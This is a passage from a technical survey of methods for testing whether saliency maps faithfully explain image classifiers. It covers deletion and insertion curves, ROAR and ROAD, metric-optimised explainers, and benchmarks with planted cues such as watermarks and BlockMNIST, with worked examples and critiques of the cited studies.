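where pᵢ and qᵢ are the two maps' values at pixel i. The divergence is 0 if the maps are identical. On STL-10, it was 0.461 for KMEx and 2.598 for ProtoPNet. But KMEx shares nearly all of its calculations with the ResNet, while ProtoPNet has different weights and may rely on different evidence. If it does, its maps ought to differ. The divergence measures how closely a new classifier's maps match the old one's, which is useful when the goal is to convert a network without changing it, but a high value doesn't make ProtoPNet's maps unfaithful to ProtoPNet. We would also need the divergence between two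 ordinary ResNets with different seeds to know whether 2.598 is large.

A prototype can still include background. For one STL-10 bird image, the map of the pixels that matched the nearest prototype highlighted the head, beak and eyes, but also some of the sky. Seeing the prototype helps a user ask whether the sky affects the classification, but answering that requires changing the sky and checking whether the output changes.

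Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interpretability by generalized distillation in Supervised Classification*, define interpretability without maps or human judgement. They call a classifier B interpretable to the extent that another model A can learn to imitate it. In their theoretical version, each model has an "entropy" H, which counts the ways it could assign classes to the regions into which it divides the space of possible images. Their definition simplifies to

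I = min(H_A / H_B, 1)

so any imitator with at least as high an entropy as B gives a perfect score, even if no person could understand either model. In their experiments, they instead train A on B's predictions and measure how much closer its outputs come to B's. A decision tree that imitated a four-layer network was more accurate on MNIST than on Fashion-MNIST, yet the network's interpretability score was lower on MNIST. The score also changes with the choice of imitator, so a claim that one classifier is more interpretable than another has to specify which model is doing the imitating.

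## Measuring faithfulness by removing pixels

A faithful saliency map assigns its highest scores to the pixels that the classifier's output depends on most. Removing those pixels from a photograph of a ship should therefore lower the classifier's score for "ship" more than removing the same number of other pixels. Researchers use tests based on this premise to score and rank saliency methods. The rankings can conflict with the results of randomization tests, as they did for guided backpropagation.

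Most networks need a value at every position, so researchers can't delete a pixel outright. They replace it with another value, such as black, the dataset's average colour or the matching pixel from a blurred copy of the image. The choice of replacement can determine which saliency method ranks highest.

### Deletion and insertion curves

The oldest version of the test is called pixel flipping, because in early experiments on MNIST researchers turned white pixels black and black pixels white. It works as follows:

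1. Rank the pixels by their scores in the saliency map.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixel, or a small group of pixels, and record the class score.
3. Replace the next ones as well, and continue down the ranking.
4. Plot the class score against the number of pixels replaced.

This order is called most relevant first, and a faithful map should make the curve fall steeply. Researchers also use the opposite order, least relevant first, where a faithful map should keep the curve high for as long as possible.

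The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, summarises the first kind of curve. If x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements and there are L replacements in all,

AOPC = [1/(L + 1)] · Σₖ [S(x) − S(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], where k runs from 0 to L

averaged over many images. A larger area means that the score fell faster.

Petsiuk and colleagues, who invented RISE, introduced the deletion and insertion curves that most researchers now use. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, define the areas under them as

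deletion = (1/N) · Σₖ p(image with its top k pixels replaced)

insertion = (1/N) · Σₖ p(replacement image with the top k pixels of the original put back)

where p is the probability of the class, N is the number of pixels and k runs from 1 to N. Some researchers use the raw class score instead of the probability. Deletion should be low and insertion high, and many papers report insertion minus deletion as a single measure of faithfulness. Both depend only on the order of the pixels, whereas a related metric called infidelity also uses the sizes of the scores.

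Insertion produces the same images as replacing the least relevant pixels first, but in reverse order. In each image, the top k pixels are original and the rest are replacements. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, use this to argue that the insertion and deletion areas add up to 1 if both use the same replacement pixels. But their deletion formula removes the least relevant pixels first, whereas the usual deletion curve removes the most relevant first. The area under the usual curve can't in general be worked out from the insertion curve.

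The two curves can favour different maps of the same image. Suppose the class score is max(x₁, x₂) + 0.6x₃, so either of the first two pixels is enough to give the first term its full value. All three pixels are 1, so the score is 1.6, and removed pixels are set to 0.

| Order of pixels | Score after each deletion | Score after each insertion |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.6, 1.6, 1.6 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1.6, 1, 0 | 1, 1.6, 1.6 |
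| 1, 2, 3 | 1.6, 0.6, 0 | 1, 1, 1.6 |

The order 3, 1, 2 has the best deletion area, and 1, 3, 2 has the best insertion area. Deleting pixel 1 first changes nothing because pixel 2 still has the same effect, although the two together contribute more than pixel 3. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) gives a more familiar example: a bicycle is still recognisable after any one pixel is removed, but much harder to recognise without a wheel.

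Møller and colleagues prove that a single ranking of pixels is best at every subset size if the best set of n pixels is always contained in the best set of n + 1. They concede that this condition is unrealistic for many models. It fails for deletion in the example, where the best single pixel to delete is pixel 3 but the best two are pixels 1 and 2.

### The replacement value can pick the winner

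Even a linear classifier, in which one pixel can't substitute for another, has no single correct order for removing pixels. Suppose the class score is f(x) = 2x₁ + 3x₂ and the image is (0.9, 0.5), which gives a score of 1.8 + 1.5 = 3.3. The last column gives the average of the scores after the first and second deletions, and lower is better.

| Replacement values | Deleted first | Original score | After one deletion | After two | Deletion area |
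|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), black | Pixel 1 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| (0, 0), black | Pixel 2 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.90 |
| (0.5, 0.1) | Pixel 1 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.90 |
| (0.5, 0.1) | Pixel 2 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.70 |

For the same classifier and image, the best order for removing pixels depends on the values that replace them. If the replacement is black, the best order starts with pixel 1, as in gradient × input, (1.8, 1.5). If the replacement values are (0.5, 0.1), it starts with pixel 2, as in the gradient map, (2, 3).

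The reason is that replacing pixel i with the value rᵢ lowers a linear classifier's score by

wᵢ · (xᵢ − rᵢ)

This is the score that integrated gradients gives the pixel when its baseline is r. The choice of replacement value for a deletion test on a linear classifier therefore determines the winner, which is integrated gradients with that same value as its baseline. The gradient wins with (0.5, 0.1) only because this replacement darkens both pixels by 0.4, so the order depends only on the weights.

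MNIST is an extreme case because its backgrounds are black. Replacing a background pixel with black doesn't change the image, so the test can't measure that pixel's importance. A map that correctly ranks the distinctive gap on the left side of a 3 first gets a worse score, because its first deletions have no effect. Integrated gradients with a black baseline also assigns no importance to black pixels, so the test can't reveal this flaw. Flipping the pixels, as in the early experiments, would turn the gap white and might well change the classifier's answer.

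*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) proves for linear classifiers that gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all give the best order when the replacement is zero. It also claims that the gradient and SmoothGrad are best when the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each deleted pixel, but the gradient's order is then the reverse of the best one. Such noise brightens a pixel by 0.5 on average, so in the example the score rises to 4.3 if pixel 1 is deleted first and to 4.8 if pixel 2 is. Lower is better, so pixel 1 should come first, whereas the gradient puts pixel 2 first. The gradient's order would be best if the test instead darkened every deleted pixel by the same amount. The paper is still correct that the replacement can change which method ranks best.

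### How much rankings change in practice

Picard and colleagues ran the deletion test on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with more than 15 saliency methods and over 2,000 images. They tried 11 replacements for the deleted pixels, including random noise, single values such as zero or the mean, shuffled or averaged pixels from the same area, and versions of the image that kept only some of its frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the replacement used. The same happened with a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and processes them together.

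Other rankings are much more stable across replacements. Schinagl and colleagues report deletion areas for eight existing methods and two versions of their own, using a black image, a grey one and a blurred copy as replacements. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the three rankings are identical except that two neighbouring methods swap places under black. Møller and colleagues found that three methods kept the same order under noise, black and blur, although their own method's lead over RISE shrank from 0.199 with black to 0.063 with blur.

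These findings don't necessarily contradict each other, because Picard and colleagues tried a wider range of replacements. They note that earlier work, which found stable rankings with insertion minus deletion, had mostly used replacements that leave much of the image's information in place. When they tried replacements that remove more of it, the rankings changed again. A method that wins with black, grey and blur has passed a useful check, but someone who reports only one replacement could have picked the one that most favours their method.

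### Images the network has never seen

The class score may also fall just because the altered image is unlike the training data. Srinivas and Fleuret saw signs of this when they blacked out pixels in ImageNet photographs. Deleting the top pixels chosen by several saliency methods changed VGG-16's output about as much as deleting pixels at random. Their explanation is that random deletion scatters sharp edges across the image, and these easily mislead the network. A saliency map could therefore do well on the test by choosing pixels whose removal creates many edges.

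They proposed deleting the least important pixels instead and measuring how little the output changes. A good map should find pixels that the network can do without. On this test their own method, FullGrad, changed the output less than Grad-CAM, the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients did. (FullGrad adds up gradient × input and similar maps for the constant terms, or biases, inside the network.)

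Srinivas and Fleuret say only that replacing the least relevant pixels first partly separates the effect of the edges from the effect of the missing pixels. Deleting one solid area of sky creates fewer edges than deleting the same number of scattered pixels, so smooth maps have an advantage whether or not they are faithful. This procedure is also insertion in reverse, so continuing until most of the image is gone produces images as strange as those in an insertion test.

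Picard and colleagues measured how strange each altered image was to the network by taking the distance between its internal representation and that of the nearest training image. On average, 80 per cent of the area under the insertion curve came from images far from the training data, whereas most of the area under the deletion curve came from images close to it. Insertion gave more stable rankings than deletion on ResNet-50, but they suspect that it mainly favours maps that make a blank image look normal in as few steps as possible. This stability may therefore have little to do with faithfulness.

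They also found that the replacements that removed the most information produced the strangest images. Even when the whole image was replaced, the network still confidently assigned it to some class for most of the replacements. A generative model that fills the gaps with realistic content avoids the strangeness but may put the evidence back. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow, and the test deletes the snow, the generative model will probably fill the hole with more snow.

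Their remedy is to build a separate replacement image for each network. They search for an image that sets every unit in the network's second-to-last layer to zero, so that the class scores come only from the biases of the last layer. To keep the image somewhat natural, they fix the strength of each frequency at the average for the dataset and change only the phases, which determine where the patterns fall:

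minimise ‖h(F⁻¹(r · e^{iφ}))‖² over the phases φ

Here h is the network up to its second-to-last layer, r holds the average strengths, and F⁻¹ turns frequencies back into pixels. The resulting images look very different across networks, and they gave a better trade-off than the existing replacements.

This is a sensible improvement, but the evidence for it is partly circular. Picard and colleagues judge how much information a replacement removes by how far the class scores fall, which is close to the objective of their search. A replacement image that is neutral as a whole might stop being neutral when a piece of it is placed next to half a ship. A better trade-off also doesn't show that the resulting ranking of methods is correct.

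### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues answered the problem of strange images with ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". If a network has trained on images with missing pixels, such images no longer surprise it. The procedure is:

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image with the original network.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels in each image with the average colour.
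3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and compare it with the accuracy after random pixels are replaced.

The better the map, the more useful information should be gone, and the lower the new network's accuracy should be.

Hooker and colleagues used ImageNet and two narrower datasets, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species). The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking of pixels. SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad did clearly better. Srinivas and Fleuret later found that FullGrad lowered accuracy more than SmoothGrad-squared on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), averaged over three training runs.

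The test takes much more computation than an ordinary deletion test, which needs no training. Hooker and colleagues replaced 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the pixels and trained five ResNet-50 networks at each level, so testing one saliency method on one dataset required 25 networks.

Srinivas and Fleuret raise the more basic objection that the retrained network is a different network, which may use parts of the image that the original ignored. Suppose that a classifier recognises ships only by the hull, and the map correctly highlights the hull. Once the hulls are removed, the new network can learn to recognise ships by the water. Its accuracy stays high, so the faithful map gets a bad score. A map that highlighted both the hull and the water would score better, even though the original classifier never used the water. ROAR therefore measures how informative the highlighted pixels are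 about the class in the dataset, not necessarily how much the original network relied on them.

The gradient may also have done poorly because its maps are speckled, so deleting its top pixels leaves many of their neighbours in place. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so a retrained network can learn to use those that remain. The result shows that the deleted pixels weren't essential for learning the task, but the original network could still have relied on them.

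### When the hole gives the answer away

Retraining creates a further problem, because the positions of the missing pixels can reveal the class. Suppose a map of an MNIST image marks exactly the strokes of a 3. Replacing those pixels with grey leaves a grey 3 on a black background. A network trained on such images can still recognize the digit from its shape, so its accuracy hardly falls and a perfect map looks useless. Similarly, cutting a ship out of an STL-10 photograph leaves a ship-shaped hole.

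Rong and colleagues designed ROAD, short for "remove and debias", to hide the hole. ROAD replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little random noise. If several adjacent pixels are missing, their values depend on each other, and the computer finds them all at once by solving a system of linear equations. For example, a row of pixels might read 0.2, missing, missing, 0.8. With equal weights for the left and right neighbours, the missing values a and b must satisfy

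a = (0.2 + b)/2 and b = (a + 0.8)/2

which gives 0.4 and 0.6. The gap becomes a smooth slope, and the noise makes the filled pixels harder to recognise by their smoothness.

ROAD then tests the original network without retraining, so it also avoids the objection that a retrained network may use different evidence from the original. Rong and colleagues report that it needs up to 99 per cent less computation than ROAR.

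ROAD's filling has a drawback, because it copies information from the surroundings. If the test deletes part of the sky, ROAD fills the hole with something close to sky, and the output of a classifier that relies on the sky may hardly change. This is a milder form of the husky problem. Picard and colleagues want a replacement that doesn't depend on the image, so that the evidence is gone, while ROAD uses the image to hide the hole. No replacement can fully do both, because a value that blends in with its surroundings must carry some information about them.

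### Methods trained to win

Srinivas and Fleuret found that the best way to display FullGrad depended on the test. Absolute values gave good results for pixel removal and ROAR. Keeping the signs worked better for turning an MNIST 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels. They remarked that if researchers had an unambiguous metric, the best strategy would be to optimise it directly.

In 2026, two teams optimized saliency maps directly for the deletion and insertion metrics. AHA, a method by Schinagl and colleagues, trains a second network, called the explainer, to produce maps for one fixed classifier. For each training image, the explainer produces a map, and AHA replaces parts of the image in the order the map gives and runs the classifier on the altered images. Training then adjusts the explainer to lower the area under the deletion curve and raise the area under the insertion curve.

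Sorting makes this kind of training difficult, because a small change in a pixel's score usually leaves the ranking unchanged and occasionally swaps two pixels, and neither provides a useful gradient. Schinagl and colleagues therefore use a soft ranking in which a pixel can be, say, 70 per cent in fifth place and 30 per cent in sixth. The masks become partly transparent, and small changes in the saliency map cause small changes in the areas.

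During training, the explainer ranks regions instead of single pixels, on grids whose size varies at random from 7 × 7 to 28 × 28. This is meant to keep it from using fine patterns that exploit weaknesses in the classifier's architecture. A map made of such patterns would have an excellent deletion score, since a few well-placed dots can ruin a prediction, but it wouldn't show what the classifier normally relies on.

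Ra-NEM, the method of Møller and colleagues, trains a network that takes the classifier's internal representations as input. Each training step picks a random number k and adjusts the saliency map so that the top k pixels alone keep the predicted class's probability high. It replaces the other pixels with black, blur or noise, chosen at random.

Schinagl and colleagues compared methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using ViT-B/16. MDA in this table also optimises the metrics, but it runs a new search for each image. TIS removes different sets of patches and measures how the output changes.

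| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 0.251 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 1.167 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 13.645 |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.016 |
| AHA with three extra training steps on each image | 0.121 | 0.649 | 0.547 |

These scores give some idea of how much the older methods could have improved, but they are weak evidence that AHA's maps are faithful. An optimiser can lower the deletion area by removing the evidence the network usually relies on or by merely confusing the network. Before anyone optimised the metric, a good score at least meant that a method built on other principles had correctly predicted which deletions would quickly lower the network's confidence.

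A test that the method wasn't trained on is more informative. Schinagl and colleagues ran ROAD on a subset of 5,000 images that the classifier recognised with high confidence:

| Method | Insertion minus deletion | ROAD, difference between the two orders |
|---|---|---|
| TIS | 0.565 | 0.543 |
| MDA | 0.624 | 0.498 |
| AHA | 0.716 | 0.555 |

MDA does better than TIS on the metric MDA optimises, but worse on ROAD. AHA leads on both metrics, though its lead over TIS on ROAD is only 0.012. This result is evidence for AHA, but ROAD is also a removal test and shares the premise of the others.

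Schinagl and colleagues also applied an explainer trained for one classifier to another. On ViT-B/16, an AHA explainer trained for ViT-B/32 scored 0.650 for insertion minus deletion, compared with 0.624 for MDA, even though MDA had optimised its maps for ViT-B/16. On ViT-B/32, the explainer trained for ViT-B/16 scored 0.683, below MDA's 0.708. Schinagl and colleagues suggest that the two classifiers rely on similar parts of the object when they classify it correctly. If so, a map can score highly by finding the object, while containing little information about the network it is meant to explain.

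To test AHA on a shortcut, researchers trained ViT-B/16 further on images in which every pair of sunglasses came with a small white circle, and the classifier learned to use the circle. The explainer for the original classifier kept highlighting ordinary features of the images. The map shifted to the circle only after extra training steps with the altered classifier. AHA doesn't use the classifier when it makes a map, so without those steps, randomizing all the classifier's weights would leave the map exactly the same.

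Ra-NEM depends on the classifier when it makes a map. Møller and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.051 between its maps before and after randomization, and count this as a pass. But randomization gives the explaining network internal representations unlike any it was trained on, so its maps would probably change even if the original ones were unfaithful.

Training for the metric doesn't guarantee the best score either. Ra-NEM had the highest average for insertion minus deletion over four classifiers and 1,000 images, 0.494 against 0.422 for RISE. On VGG-16, however, it came fifth, 0.139 behind RISE. Møller and colleagues suspect this is because Ra-NEM predicts each map in a single pass, whereas most of its rivals work on the classifier's output for the image being explained.

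### A breast MRI classifier

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested saliency methods on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. The classifier was right on 57 per cent of the 116 test scans. They argue that this moderate accuracy doesn't invalidate the comparison, because a map should be faithful to whatever the network learned.

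They compared four ways of deleting a patch. Black and white replaced it with values far outside the range of the test scans. A third option used the lowest brightness in the scan. The last, attention masking, blocks the patch inside the transformer, so that it has no influence on the output and needs no replacement value. These are the deletion areas for four of the rankings they tested, where lower is better:

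| Ranking | Black | White | Lowest brightness | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with the transformer's attention weights, which control how much each patch draws on the others. HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients.

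Poolpol and colleagues conclude that rankings depend strongly on how the test deletes patches, but their results support a weaker claim. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout are the top two methods in every column, and the gap between them is at most 0.010, well within the margin of error. Small gaps also deserve little weight because the paper gives two different values, 0.412 and 0.445, for what appears to be the same attention-masking test of another method, GMAR.

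In the black column, random deletion does about as well as any saliency method, probably because a few patches that dark wreck the prediction wherever they are. With attention masking, by contrast, random deletion scores 0.512 and the best methods score 0.336. A researcher who had tried only black might have concluded that all the maps were worthless.

The study also shows that some comparisons are unfair. Grad-CAM explains a chosen class, but a map made from attention weights alone is the same for every class. Deletion measures the confidence in one class, so class-specific methods have an advantage. To remove this advantage, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each class-specific method's maps over the three classes. Under attention masking, this raised Grad-CAM's deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, where lower is better. A plain map of the last layer's attention scored 0.407, so Grad-CAM did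 better than the attention map before averaging and worse after it.

They infer that part of the class-specific methods' lead came from knowing the class. However, the averaged versions also used absolute gradients, whereas the originals discarded negative values, so averaging alone may not explain the change in Grad-CAM's score. Averaging the maps without changing how negative values are handled would separate the two effects.

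## Tests where the important pixels are known

In a deletion test, a class score may fall because evidence was removed or just because the altered image looks strange. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity if they already know which pixels the classifier uses, because they can compare the saliency map with that reference answer. They get reference answers from three sources, each of which depends on an assumption about the classifier.

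| Source of the reference | Premise | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| People mark the important pixels | The classifier uses the same evidence as people | The classifier relies on water, snow or a copyright tag |
| Only certain pixels in the dataset predict the label | An accurate classifier depends on those pixels alone | Other pixels help indirectly, or affect the output without helping |
| Researchers set the network's weights by hand | The network's formula shows how much each input matters | The formula allows several answers, and trained networks may behave differently |

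Agreement with human marks is a measure of plausibility. The other two sources are meant to measure faithfulness.

### What people mark

*Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) is a collection of eight image datasets with marked regions. People marked the regions in five of them. In a set of lung scans, for example, up to four radiologists marked each scan, and a nodule counted if at least half of them agreed on it. In another set, annotators marked 3,454 photographs of men and women. The other three use the outline of the main object in place of human marks. One of these contains 7,390 photographs of cats and dogs from 37 breeds.

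Zhang and colleagues compare the saliency maps with the marked regions using intersection over union (IoU) and the pointing game, which counts how often a map's highest-scoring pixel falls inside the marked region. They call this match "alignment" and measure faithfulness separately, with insertion curves.

Some labels, such as "no nodule" in the lung dataset, have no obvious region to mark as the reason for them. The dataset has 2,625 images with a nodule and 2,625 without. Only those with a nodule have marks, although a classifier must also recognise healthy tissue.

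### Objects pasted onto scenes

Yang and Kim (2019) created BAM, a dataset of 100,000 images, by cutting objects out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes. It combines ten kinds of object with ten kinds of scene in equal numbers, so the object gives no information about the scene. Each image has two labels, such as "dog" and "bedroom". Yang and Kim trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, assuming that the first would rely on the object more than the second would.

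They computed maps of the same image for both networks and compared the average importance of the object's pixels:

contrast = A(object network) − A(scene network)

If a method gives the dog's pixels an average of 0.8 for the object network and 0.3 for the scene network, the contrast is the difference, 0.5. An edge detector has a contrast of 0 because its map is the same for both networks. Yang and Kim found that some saliency methods were more likely than others to mark unimportant pixels as important.

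From the premise, we know which network should rely on the dog more, but not by how much. The dog may still affect the scene network, because it covers part of the bedroom and has sharp, artificial edges. A method with a contrast of 0.5 is therefore not necessarily more faithful than one with a contrast of 0.3. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, criticise BAM for comparing networks instead of scoring each map on its own. But the comparison helps when a method highlights the dog only because it stands out, since the method will do so for both networks and the effect will cancel.

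In another part of BAM, the dog appears in only some of the scene classes, so it helps predict the scene. Yang and Kim expected a good map to give such a dog more importance. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, objected that the network could ignore the dog, because the scene alone is always enough. They found a similar problem with the planted background bug of Adebayo and colleagues. A network trained on those images was accurate with the animal alone, with the background alone and with both, so we can't tell from its accuracy which of the two it normally relies on.

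### Forcing the network to use a cue

To make sure that a network uses a particular cue, Zhou and colleagues remove the usefulness of everything else:

1. Take photographs of two bird species that are easily confused, such as two kinds of tern.
2. Keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise.
3. Alter the images whose new label is positive, for example by adding a watermark, and leave the others unchanged.
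4. Train a ResNet-34 on the result and check its accuracy.

A network that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). With r = 0.5, both labels are equally likely for every image, so this limit is 50 per cent. Each pair of species has 200 test images. The probability of guessing at least 95 per cent of them correctly is below 1 in 10⁴⁰, so a network with that accuracy must be using the alteration.

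They used five alterations: a blurred margin, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colours, a stripe of random pixels and a watermark. If U is the set of pixels that the alteration can affect and sᵢ is the map's score for pixel i, the share of importance in the right place is

Attr = Σ |sᵢ| over U / Σ |sᵢ| over the whole image

Zhou and colleagues expected close to 100 per cent of a saliency map's importance to fall in the regions known to matter. They trained 100 networks, 70 of which exceeded 95 per cent accuracy, and tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. No method consistently came close. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69 per cent of its importance in regions that covered 40 per cent of the image. A random map would have placed 40 per cent there.

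They also computed maps at different points in training. As a network becomes more accurate, it must rely more on the alteration, so the share should rise. It rose steadily only for SHAP with the watermark, and the trend was weak or noisy for most other combinations of method and alteration.

The methods were often better at identifying a watermark that was present than at showing that the absence of one mattered. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network checks for the watermark and outputs "negative" if there is none. LIME can hide an existing watermark and measure the effect on the output, but it can't easily add a missing one.

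Some of these low scores may understate how well the map finds the right place. Suppose U covers a tenth of the image and its pixels score nine times as high as the others on average. The map would clearly highlight the right place, but its share would be only 50 per cent, because the small scores elsewhere add up to the same total as the scores in U.

Pixels outside U can be useful, although Zhou and colleagues say they can't contribute to the high accuracy. For example, a network might compare the centre of a photograph with the margin to tell whether the centre has been darkened, since the bird itself may be dark. Statisticians call an input like the margin a suppressor, which carries no information about the label but helps the network interpret another input.

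For example, let pixel 1 be the sum of a signal s, which determines the label, and the scene's brightness b. Pixel 2 contains only b:

x₁ = s + b and x₂ = b, so x₁ − x₂ = s

Pixel 2 can't predict the label by itself, but the perfect classifier x₁ − x₂ depends on it as much as on pixel 1. The gradient, (1, −1), shows this correctly. If the reference answer included only pixel 1, a faithful map would get a poor score.

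### BlockMNIST

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built the BlockMNIST dataset for *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* Each image has two blocks, stacked in random order. One contains an MNIST digit that determines the label. The other, the null block, contains a square patch that gives no information about the label. An accurate classifier has to use the digit, so a good saliency map should highlight the digit and not the patch.

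In ordinary networks, the gradient highlighted both blocks when the digit's position was random, but only the digit when it was always in the top block. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to mislead it, made the gradient concentrate on the digit even when its position was random. Shah and colleagues call the problem feature leakage, meaning that the map of one image highlights places where the evidence appears in other images.

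Even a linear classifier can produce the leakage. Let t and b be the values of the top and bottom blocks, with 1 for one digit, −1 for the other and 0 for the null block. The sign of t + b identifies the digit in either position. The gradient of t + b is always (1, 1), so the null block appears as important as the digit. If the digit were always at the top, the classifier could use t alone, which has a gradient of (1, 0).

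The gradient (1, 1) is correct, because changing the null block into a digit would change the score. But the map doesn't show which block contains the evidence in this image, which is what Shah and colleagues wanted to know. Gradient × input shows this in the simplified example, where the null block is 0. In the real images the null block contains a visible patch, so multiplying by the input might highlight it.

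Zhou and colleagues define their reference region differently, as every position where an alteration could appear in any class. They do this because, if one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom, a network can recognise either class just by whether the top edge has a watermark. Under this rule, the reference region for BlockMNIST would cover both blocks, and every map would score 100 per cent.

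### A watermark that predicts nothing

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether saliency methods highlight pixels because they help predict the label or because they stand out. They used 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs, resized to 128 × 128, and a light, translucent watermark. They trained networks under three conditions:

- **Informative watermark.** The watermark was on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats.
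- **Uninformative watermark.** It was on half the images of each class.
- **No watermark.** The network never saw it during training.

For each condition, Clark and colleagues trained five networks with different initial weights on each of five random splits of the data. All the networks had the same small convolutional architecture.

Accuracy was measured by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen dog gets a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat. The networks trained with the informative watermark had clearly learned to use it as a shortcut, since their AUROC was 0.92 on test images similar to the training images but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. For the networks trained with the uninformative watermark, the AUROC was about 0.89 on both kinds of test image.

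Clark and colleagues then computed maps of every test image with and without the watermark. They took absolute values and divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average over the whole image:

RIW = [(1/|W|) · Σ |sᵢ| over W] / [(1/D) · Σ |sᵢ| over the image]

where W is the set of 1,983 watermark pixels and D is the total number of pixels, 16,384. The ratio was typically about 2 when the watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent. This was true in all three conditions, including for networks that had never seen a watermark in training. An edge detector gave similar results.

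The table shows how much of the variation in this ratio each factor explained. Gradient SHAP approximates SHAP by averaging gradients, and LRP-ε and LRP-αβ are two versions of LRP.

| Method | Watermark present or absent | All three training conditions | Informative or uninformative watermark in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeconvNet | 45% | 31% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 64% | 11% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 10% | 2% |
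| LRP-ε | 67% | 8% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 54% | 15% | 3% |

Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps depend more on how much a feature stands out than on how informative it is. This casts doubt on the common practice of using the maps to look for shortcuts. For example, the map of the copyright tag on the horse photographs might have looked much the same even if the classifier had not relied on the tag. The evidence that the classifier did rely on it came from editing the images.

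The last column somewhat exaggerates the result, because Clark and colleagues pooled images with and without the watermark. Suppose the ratio were 1 for every network on images without a watermark, and on watermarked images were 2.2 for networks trained on the informative watermark and 2.0 for those trained on the uninformative one. The training condition would then explain all the variation among watermarked images, but less than 1 per cent of the variation overall. In the real data, the two conditions were hard to tell apart even among watermarked images, except with LRP-αβ.

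Another conclusion, that the maps are largely independent of the network, is less certain, because an uninformative watermark can still affect the output. A network trained with watermarks may learn to subtract them from the image underneath, as in the suppressor example. Watermarks also affected the networks trained without them, whose AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test images had one. Faithful maps should therefore give the watermark some importance in every condition. Measuring how much would require removing the watermark from each image and recording the change in each network's output.

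In another experiment, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour encoding, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black, and retrained the networks. The pictures looked the same and accuracy was similar, but the watermark now lowered the importance ratio for Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, and for integrated gradients in two of the three conditions. They take this as evidence that these methods respond to the raw pixel values. For integrated gradients, a more specific explanation is the baseline. A baseline of 0 means black under the usual encoding but white under the reversed one, so the same setting compares the image with a different colour, and a light watermark differs less from white than from black.

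A second experiment, on 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, changed the brightness of the whole image instead. Again, every method except DeconvNet gave the brightness values more importance in brightened images and less in darkened ones, regardless of what the network had learned. The study covers one architecture per task and doesn't include the plain gradient or Grad-CAM.

These results also create a problem for benchmarks, because if the planted feature stands out, a method can score well by highlighting whatever stands out. Clark and colleagues therefore call for planted features that blend into the image. This problem may partly explain SHAP's lead in the test by Zhou and colleagues, who also used Gradient SHAP and found that its score rose as they made the watermark more visible. But its score also rose as the network became more accurate, which the watermark's visibility alone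 wouldn't explain.

### Grids and hidden shapes

Researchers can also control for salience by making two maps of the same image that ought to differ. BAM does this with two networks, and grid tests do it with two or more classes. In the grid pointing game of Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), nine photographs from different classes form a 3 × 3 grid. A saliency method explains each of the nine classes in turn, and its score is the share of positive importance in the matching cell:

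share for class c = Σ max(sᵢ, 0) over cell c / Σ max(sᵢ, 0) over the grid

A method that ignores the class gives the same map for all nine classes. The shares of that map in the nine photographs add up to 1, so the method's average score is 1/9, or 11 per cent, even if one photograph stands out. Guided backpropagation would probably score close to this because its map largely redraws the whole grid.

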